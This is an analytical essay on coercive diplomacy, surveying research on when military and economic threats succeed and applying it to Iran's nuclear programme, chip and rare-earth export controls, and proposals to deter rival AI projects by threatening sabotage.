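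Sechser's later chapter, *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, reaches a similar prediction without relying on that mistake. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1. The challenger would win a war with probability p, and war would cost it k. The target is either "weak", meaning that war would cost it w, or "tough", with a lower cost t. A target will give up anything up to p plus its own cost of war, because refusing would leave it no better off. The challenger can therefore make a safe demand of p + t, which both types accept, or a risky demand of p + w, which only a weak target accepts. In a single crisis, it gains more on average from the risky demand when the probability that the target is tough is below

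(w − t) / (w + k).

Military strength raises the target's costs and lowers the challenger's own. If w is 0.2, t is 0.1 and k is 0.2, the challenger takes the risk when the chance of meeting a tough target is below 25 per cent. Doubling the target's costs and halving the challenger's raises that threshold to 40 per cent. Because the stronger state is willing to demand more, its threats fail more often: if every probability of a tough target is equally likely beforehand, the overall chance of failure rises from about 3 per cent to 8 per cent.

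In the chapter's model, the possibility of a second crisis gives weak targets a reason to refuse demands they would otherwise accept, because refusing can make them look tough. The model also has the odd implication that a target known to be tough will concede more often, because challengers will ask it for less. When observers take a concession as proof of weakness, the target may have conceded because the challenger had already lowered its demand.

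If strong states misjudge their targets, they could avoid some wars by asking for less or offering more in return. If they are instead gambling sensibly, they accept a low success rate for the chance of larger gains, and power is still an advantage. Sechser's data cannot settle which account is right, because they record the type of demand but not its size. Haun and others believe the United States asks for too much, often regime change or part of the target's homeland.

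Sechser illustrates both accounts with the Soviet demands on Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands and a revised border to protect Leningrad from a German attack. His negotiators spent months trying to find out how far Finland would go, once asking about one island after another on a map. Finland refused, and the Soviet Union invaded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 people on the Soviet side, and Finland ceded more than Stalin had first demanded. Finnish fears of further demands look reasonable in hindsight, because Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in autumn 1939 and the Soviet Union annexed all three in 1940. The case can support either account, because Stalin misjudged the Finns' willingness to fight but also pressed for more when he could have accepted their counteroffers.

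The published data stop in 2001, so they leave out the 2003 ultimatum to Iraq and every threat since. Sechser applied his argument to a more recent case in the *Washington Post* in March 2022, writing that Putin was discovering in Ukraine how overwhelming military power can be a curse. One war that fits the argument adds little to the statistical evidence, but a later version of the dataset would need to include cases like it.

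### Whether cheap force makes threats less believable

Chamberlain has another explanation for the poor American record. In *Cheap Threats*, she argues that the United States has made force too easy to use. It has volunteer soldiers, contractors, drones and precision weapons, its allies share the burden, and it borrows to pay for its wars. When making a threat and carrying it out require little sacrifice, a government that barely cares about the outcome can threaten as readily as one that cares a great deal. The target therefore learns nothing about American resolve. Chamberlain suggests bringing back the draft and paying for military operations out of current revenue.

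Her main statistical evidence is that the American success rate fell after the Cold War. As described earlier, that fall almost disappears if Sechser is right about three disputed cases. Even on her own coding, the difference between the two periods is based on 19 cases and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.198).

Sechser also finds the logic odd, because if the United States could use force with little sacrifice, targets would have every reason to expect it. Chamberlain answers that they doubt American staying power. In her case studies, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the United States to "drop a few bombs and go home". For Sechser, this shows that the kind of force that matters still requires large sacrifices. Bombing may not, but a long ground war does. President Obama announced in 2011 that he would send no ground troops to Libya, and Gaddafi understood the limits of American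 resolve.

Sechser's argument is stronger. Cheap force could at most explain American failures since the later years of the Cold War, when the United States began to adopt these methods. In his dataset, powerful challengers perform poorly over a much longer period, and they include many other countries. Chamberlain's broader point, that costly actions are more informative than cheap ones, is consistent with Sechser's own finding on shows of force.

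### Audience costs and the threats of democracies

In 1994 the political scientist James Fearon proposed that leaders can make threats believable by putting their own political position at risk. Audience costs are the domestic penalty a leader suffers for making a public threat and then backing down. Suppose a leader would lose 10 by conceding and 15 by going to war, and so would rather concede. If a public threat adds 8 to the loss from backing down, the total is 18, and war becomes the better choice. An opponent who sees this should give way. If both leaders have committed themselves this way, neither can retreat and they fight.

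Fearon suggested that democratic leaders face higher audience costs because they answer to voters. Many scholars concluded that threats by democracies should work more often, and several statistical studies seemed to support this. In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) reexamined the data behind these studies and found only weak support for the claim.

Most of the studies used one of two standard datasets, a list of militarised disputes and a list of international crises. The researchers who compiled them wanted to study how conflicts begin, so they included cases in which nobody made a coercive demand, such as airspace violations, shooting between border guards, American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947, and North Korea's surprise invasion of the South in 1950. Downes and Sechser found that the two datasets contain few threats of any kind, and few successful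 ones by democracies. Sechser compared the datasets with his own and found that, even with generous matching, only 6.6 per cent of the disputes and 26.9 per cent of the crises between 1918 and 2001 correspond to one of his compellent threats. Many democratic "victories" in these data therefore cannot be evidence that democratic threats are believable.

In Sechser's data, which contain only threats, the democratic advantage disappears. Democracies succeeded 40.0 per cent of the time and other states 42.1 per cent. With only 65 democratic threats, the data rule out a large advantage but not a small one. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a democratic disadvantage of 16 percentage points to an advantage of 12. The comparison also covers only compellent threats, so democracies might still be better at deterrence. Democracies could also be better at compellence but succeed no more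 often because they take on harder cases.

The best defence of audience costs is that this result does not test the theory. In *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, a reply to the historian Marc Trachtenberg, Slantchev points out that democracy is not part of Fearon's model, which shows only what follows if backing down is costly. Fearon offered the link with democracy as a "plausible working hypothesis", and later theorists came to doubt it. Opposition parties in a democracy can say anything to win votes, so their criticism tells voters little, while critics in a dictatorship may be too frightened to speak. But some dictators have more to lose than elected leaders do if they fall from power. If audience costs do not depend on the type of government in any simple way, one would expect equal success rates.

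This preserves Fearon's model but gives up the claim that made it popular. It also leaves open whether audience costs matter much in real crises. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders avoided threats that would bind them, and the public cared more about the policy than about whether leaders kept their word. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a hard line punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

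Slantchev draws the opposite conclusion from the same caution. He argues that if backing down carried no penalty, leaders would have no reason to keep their threats vague or private. That is a fair point, and it helps explain why audience costs would rarely appear in the record even if they were real. But Snyder and Borghard explain the vagueness more simply, arguing that leaders would be foolish to commit themselves before learning how determined the other side is. Slantchev himself doubts that leaders can often use audience costs as a tool.

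How far the evidence supports audience costs depends heavily on how the term is defined. Slantchev cites the border dispute between India and China before their war in 1962. Prime Minister Nehru had kept the negotiations secret for years, until the opposition forced him to publish the letters. After the public outcry, his government refused the concessions China wanted and tried to push the Chinese back. Public opinion made compromise harder, but Indians were angry at the prospect of conceding territory, which would have been unpopular whether or not Nehru had made a threat. Their anger therefore does not count as an audience cost under Snyder and Borghard's narrow definition. The case is good evidence that an aroused public can constrain a leader, but it gives only weak support to the idea that leaders can create this constraint by making threats.

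Because Sechser finds that shows of force are associated with success and democracy is not, he doubts that public commitments work better than spending money on military preparations. The two are hard to separate. Fearon himself thought that the public punishes a leader more for deploying troops and then conceding than for conceding at once, so a mobilisation can create audience costs as well as financial costs. Abigail Post and Sechser took up this possibility in a 2024 article on how military signals tie leaders' hands.

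## What the findings mean for coercing states over technology

None of the studies described so far tests a threat to make a state give up advanced chips or an artificial intelligence (AI) project. The closest recorded cases concern nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes. Nine of the 37 exchanges in Jakobsen's 2007 survey were attempts to stop such programmes.

| Target | Main demand | Outcome |
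|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1992–93 | Stop obstructing inspections and violating no-fly zones | Temporary success |
| Iraq, 1997–98 | Stop obstructing inspections | Temporary success |
| Iraq, November 1998 | Stop obstructing inspections | Temporary success |
| Iraq, 2002–03 | Declare all programmes and cooperate with inspectors | Failure |
| Libya, 1992–97 | End weapons programmes and terrorism | Failure |
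| Libya, 1997–2003 | End weapons programmes and terrorism | Lasting success |
| North Korea, 1993–94 | Freeze nuclear programme | Temporary success |
| North Korea, from 2002 | End nuclear programme | Unfinished in 2007 |
| Iran, from 2002 | End nuclear programme | Unfinished in 2007 |

Jakobsen found the full ideal policy in none of the nine exchanges over weapons programmes, because Western states could not use force to deny the target its aim quickly and with few losses. Still, five of the seven finished exchanges produced at least temporary compliance, compared with nine of the 21 exchanges over aggression. The demands probably explain much of the difference, since all four temporary successes involved inspections or a freeze, which a government can later reverse. Only Libya gave up its programmes altogether, and North Korea had carried out six nuclear tests by the end of 2017.

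### Libya and the assurance dilemma

Libya agreed in December 2003 to abandon its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. Sanctions had left it producing half as much oil as at its peak in the 1970s, and unemployment was 25 per cent. The United States had also just invaded Iraq, and many people thought the invasion alone explained Libya's decision.

*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) shows that fear alone does not explain when Libya gave up its nuclear programme. After the attacks of September 2001, Muammar Gaddafi took American threats more seriously, but he expanded the programme. In late 2001 or early 2002, Libya paid between $100 million and $200 million for a plant with 10,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. The seller was A. Q. Khan, who ran a nuclear smuggling network from Pakistan.

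Pauly explains this with what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make it harder to believe that compliance will bring relief. A target may fear that the challenger will keep the punishment in place over another demand, or that another state will attack anyway. It may also fear that a confession will reveal misconduct the challenger did not know about and invite more pressure.

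In Libya, the United States and Britain dealt with each of these fears. Progress in the dispute over the 1988 Lockerbie airliner bombing allowed Washington to drop regime change as a goal. The two governments did not tell Israel about the secret talks of 2003, and they excluded John Bolton, a senior American official known for his hard line. In October they intercepted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, and confronted the Libyans with the evidence in private. A technical team was in Libya within two weeks. Gaddafi's son Seif later said the discreet handling had convinced his father of American and British good faith.

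Gaddafi also learned from the interception that his programme was exposed and his supplier compromised, so it increased the pressure on him as well as reassuring him. Much of the evidence comes from participants' recollections, and Seif had reason to prefer a story about trust to one about fear. Assurances had also been given before 2003. The American negotiator William Burns told the Libyans in autumn 2001 that Washington had no interest in regime change, but they remained evasive about the nuclear programme. The case does establish that a more credible threat was not enough by itself.

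Pauly finds the same difficulty in three other countries. South Africa refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1970s and 1980s because its leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. Recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that in the 1990s Iraq tried to admit only what it thought inspectors already knew, and stopped making concessions when Saddam decided nothing would get sanctions lifted. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015 after the Obama administration separated nuclear sanctions from those over missiles and foreign policy. By then Congress had agreed to limits on its power over sanctions relief, and Israel had decided against attacking alone.

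These four cases come from at least 21 occasions on which states threatened sanctions or force to stop nuclear proliferation. They show how assurances can matter, but not how often their absence causes failure. Pauly also concedes in his concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, that the size of the demand explains some of what happened. A challenger that gives up on regime change both reassures the target and asks for less, so the effect of the assurance is hard to tell apart from the effect of the smaller demand.

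### An experiment on power and assurances

Cebul and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of power with a survey experiment. In March 2018 they asked 1,028 Americans to act as policy advisers in an imaginary crisis set in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus, and threatened to harass American forces in the East China Sea if Washington refused.

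The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, while others read that the United States did. Some also read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, while others read that it had since pressed Vietnam for more.

| Effect on respondents' average rating | Chinese military superiority | China kept its earlier deal |
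|---|---|---|
| China will carry out its threat if refused (five-point scale) | +0.40 | No detectable effect |
| China will hold back if the United States complies (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| The United States should resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Power therefore weakened assurances, as the theory predicts, but it strengthened the threat about twice as much, and on balance respondents became less willing to resist. In Sechser's dataset, by contrast, stronger challengers succeeded less often. Cebul and colleagues suggest that more power could backfire where a threat is already highly credible, since it would add little to the threat and still damage the assurance. They did not test this. The median respondent in their scenario thought China as likely as not to act, so the threat had plenty of room to become more credible.

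A good record of keeping deals made China's assurances more believable without weakening its threats, which is useful for a strong state. But the effects are modest, and members of the public answering a survey risk nothing by their choice.

### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The 2015 agreement did not last. The United States reimposed its sanctions in 2018, and Iran entered the next negotiations knowing that an American president could undo what a predecessor had agreed to.

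In April 2025 President Trump opened new talks and gave Iran 60 days to reach a deal. According to Gulf News' *Timeline traces rise of crisis, collapse of deal, war and fragile ceasefire*, Iran signalled on 9 June that it would reject an American proposal. Three days later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, and Israel attacked on 13 June. The United States joined in by bombing Iran's main enrichment sites.

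The threat was evidently real, and there was a deadline. But air strikes did not deny Iran its programme in the way Jakobsen's first condition requires. Davenport (2026) reports in *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* that about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, probably survived, although Iran could not readily reach it. Iran also stopped cooperating with the IAEA and barred inspectors from the bombed sites, so the strikes left outsiders knowing less about what remained.

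A second attempt followed in February 2026. Trump sent more forces to the region and said he was considering a limited strike. An official familiar with the talks told Davenport that Iran had offered to pause enrichment, resume it later only to fuel reactors, accept monitoring and keep no stock of enriched uranium gas. American officials wanted no enrichment at all and said they had offered free nuclear fuel indefinitely. They also complained that Iran would not discuss its missiles. On 26 February the Omani mediator reported substantial progress. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked, killing Iran's supreme leader, and Trump urged Iranians to take control of their country.

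By Jakobsen's rules this is a failure, because the challenger escalated to full-scale force. It resembles his last Iraqi exchange, in which an invasion followed partial compliance. Washington had a credible threat of attack and offered an inducement, but it could not promise a quick result with small losses, and Iran responded by closing the Strait of Hormuz to shipping. Assurances were weaker still, because Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, wanted any deal to cover missiles and Iran's support for armed groups, and the previous round of talks had ended in bombing. Each of the fears Pauly describes had some basis. But Iran was also refusing a very large demand, and without records of its leaders' deliberations nobody can say whether better assurances would have changed their answer.

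The memorandum that the two governments signed on 17 June 2026 came closer to the ideal policy on paper. Davenport's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms. Both sides promised not to threaten or attack each other and gave themselves 60 days, extendable by agreement, to negotiate a nuclear settlement. Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. The United States promised to end all sanctions, supported a reconstruction fund and quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August. AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026) reported, based on wording that officials read out before the signing, that sanctions would be waived rather than permanently ended, so lasting relief apparently depended on a later agreement.

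The assurances soon weakened. Netanyahu said that Israel was not bound by the memorandum, and Trump threatened to resume attacks if there was no deal. The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. The demand was also unclear. Trump had told the *New York Times* in June that he would accept a 15-year suspension of enrichment instead of a permanent ban, but in October Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Washington had dropped its demand for zero enrichment.

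By late November the talks had stalled. Vesti.az's *СМИ*, citing the broadcaster Al Arabiya, reports that Washington wanted a clear plan for eliminating the stockpile and written guarantees that enrichment would not resume, while Iran refused to send the material abroad. Mediators could not guarantee that the fighting would not start again. Two wars had badly damaged Iran but had not produced the compliance the threats were meant to secure.

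### When an export control is coercive

Technology denial differs from coercion because withholding a technology can slow a rival even if the rival never changes its policy. An export control is coercive only if the state imposing it demands something and would lift the control in return. A simple check is to ask what the target would have to do to get the control lifted.

The Biden administration introduced controls on advanced chips in October 2022 to limit China's ability to build powerful computers and make advanced semiconductors. Its officials spoke of preserving as large a technological lead as possible, but they named no Chinese concession that would end the controls. China's refusal to change course is therefore not a failure of coercive diplomacy. It makes more sense to judge the policy by how far it slows Chinese developers, weighed against its cost to American firms and how much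 it encourages China to make its own chips.

The same applies to the American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster wrote that month that the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It closes a route by which Chinese developers could rent chips abroad that they could not import. The rule is denial towards China, but it looks more like coercion towards the data centres' owners, since they can keep their access to chips by turning Chinese customers away.

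Governments can also turn denial into a bargaining tool. In April 2025 the Trump administration, citing security, restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it reversed the decision, and the commerce secretary linked the reversal to an arrangement over Chinese rare-earth magnets.

China's rare-earth controls fit the definition of coercion better. China dominates the refining of these metals, which manufacturers need for motors, electronics and weapons. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025, after Trump announced steep new tariffs. In October it extended the controls to more metals and to some goods made abroad with Chinese material, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff from 1 November. The two presidents met on 30 October and agreed a truce. China suspended the October measures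 for a year. The United States dropped the threatened tariff and cut an existing one by ten percentage points. It also suspended, for a year, a rule that extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms.

The two governments were coercing each other, and each got part of what it wanted. Counting the truce as one side's success would repeat the error that Byman and Waxman criticised. The main concessions were suspensions, and China's April licensing requirement stayed in place, so each government could apply the pressure again. One exchange is weak evidence, but it suggests that export controls have coercive value when they are specific, painful and easy to lift. A policy of permanently holding a rival back gives up most of that value.

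The 1941 oil embargo on Japan failed partly because the United States demanded so much. In Pauly's account, it also failed because Japan could not tell whether complying would end it. Japan offered concessions in late August and early September, and Washington responded with further conditions. On 26 November it added ten more demands. Japanese leaders concluded that the embargo would remain whatever they did. The parallel with chip restrictions is loose, because a chip shortage would not immobilise a navy, but the case illustrates the risk that a target will treat an ambiguous restriction as permanent and act accordingly.

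### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the most direct proposal for applying military threats to AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to building AI far more capable than humans would endanger its rivals, whether it kept control of the system or lost it. Rivals would therefore have reason to disable the project before it succeeded. They would start with covert interference and cyberattacks, and bomb data centres if those failed. If every government expects this, all should be deterred from making an all-out bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

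The threat of sabotage is deterrent if it keeps a government from starting a project that both sides recognise as forbidden. It is compellent if the project is already running and the demand is to stop. It is often hard to tell which applies, because AI development is continuous, with nothing as visible as an army crossing a border, and a developer may regard as normal research what its rival regards as the forbidden project. Schelling's reasons for expecting compellence to be harder than deterrence would then apply to a policy designed as deterrence. If the sabotage takes place, deterrence has failed, and the attacker is using brute force to delay the project.

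Critics have focused on this uncertainty. In the RAND commentary *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt the comparison with nuclear deterrence because the effects of sabotage, and of the AI lead it is meant to prevent, are much less certain than those of a nuclear exchange. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a government could miss a rival's breakthrough or attack over one that had not happened. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the largest projects are hard to hide from espionage, that states can clarify the limits through talks, and that the alternatives are worse.

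The reply is persuasive about large data centres, which need a lot of power and many staff, but less so about software improvements. Iran's experience counts against relying on sabotage for long, because bombing its nuclear sites made the remaining programme harder to observe. A developer that expected attacks would also have reason to disperse and hide its work.

The proposal has one advantage that neither side emphasizes. Pauly observes that the most reassuring threats lose their purpose when the target complies. If a state threatens a data centre only because of a dangerous project there, it has little reason to attack once the project stops. This advantage disappears if the threatening state also wants to get ahead, because a target that stopped would be exposed to a rival that had continued. The advantage would be much stronger if both states accepted the same limit.

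### How far the findings carry over

The dataset results come from explicit military threats, mostly by states that outspent their targets. The United States and China are nuclear powers with large economies, and much of the pressure between them is economic, so Sechser's success rates cannot be used to forecast a dispute over chips. The experiment by Cebul and colleagues involves two great powers, but it measures American opinion about islands. Case studies and the experiment both support the finding that assurances matter to targets. The claim that they would matter as much in a dispute over AI is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the reasoning does not depend on the type of technology.

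Compliance would be harder to check than it was with weapons. Jakobsen notes that verification was a problem in all of his weapons cases, even though inspectors were looking for physical equipment. Inspectors can count chips and confirm that a data centre is idle, but a trained AI model is easy to copy, and an improved training method may exist only in a few researchers' heads. Demands about hardware should therefore be easier to enforce than demands about software. Inspection also brings back the fear of self-incrimination, because a full list of a country's data centres would be a target list for a government planning sabotage.

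The hardest problem is that a state that gives up a technology with military uses may be weaker in every later dispute, whereas one that withdraws from a town can defend the next one about as well as before. The challenger's promise to demand nothing more then becomes less believable, because it is easier to break. Cebul and colleagues describe this as a particularly severe version of the assurance problem. In Libya, for example, the United States and Britain helped to overthrow Gaddafi in 2011, eight years after the country disarmed, and North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their own weapons.

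A limit that the target can reverse is less dangerous to accept, which may be why Iraq and North Korea agreed to inspections and a freeze. But such a limit is also worth less to the challenger, and in all four of those exchanges compliance proved temporary. A mutual, verifiable limit on the largest AI projects might reduce this problem, since neither state would have to fall behind to comply. None of the studies tests such an arrangement.
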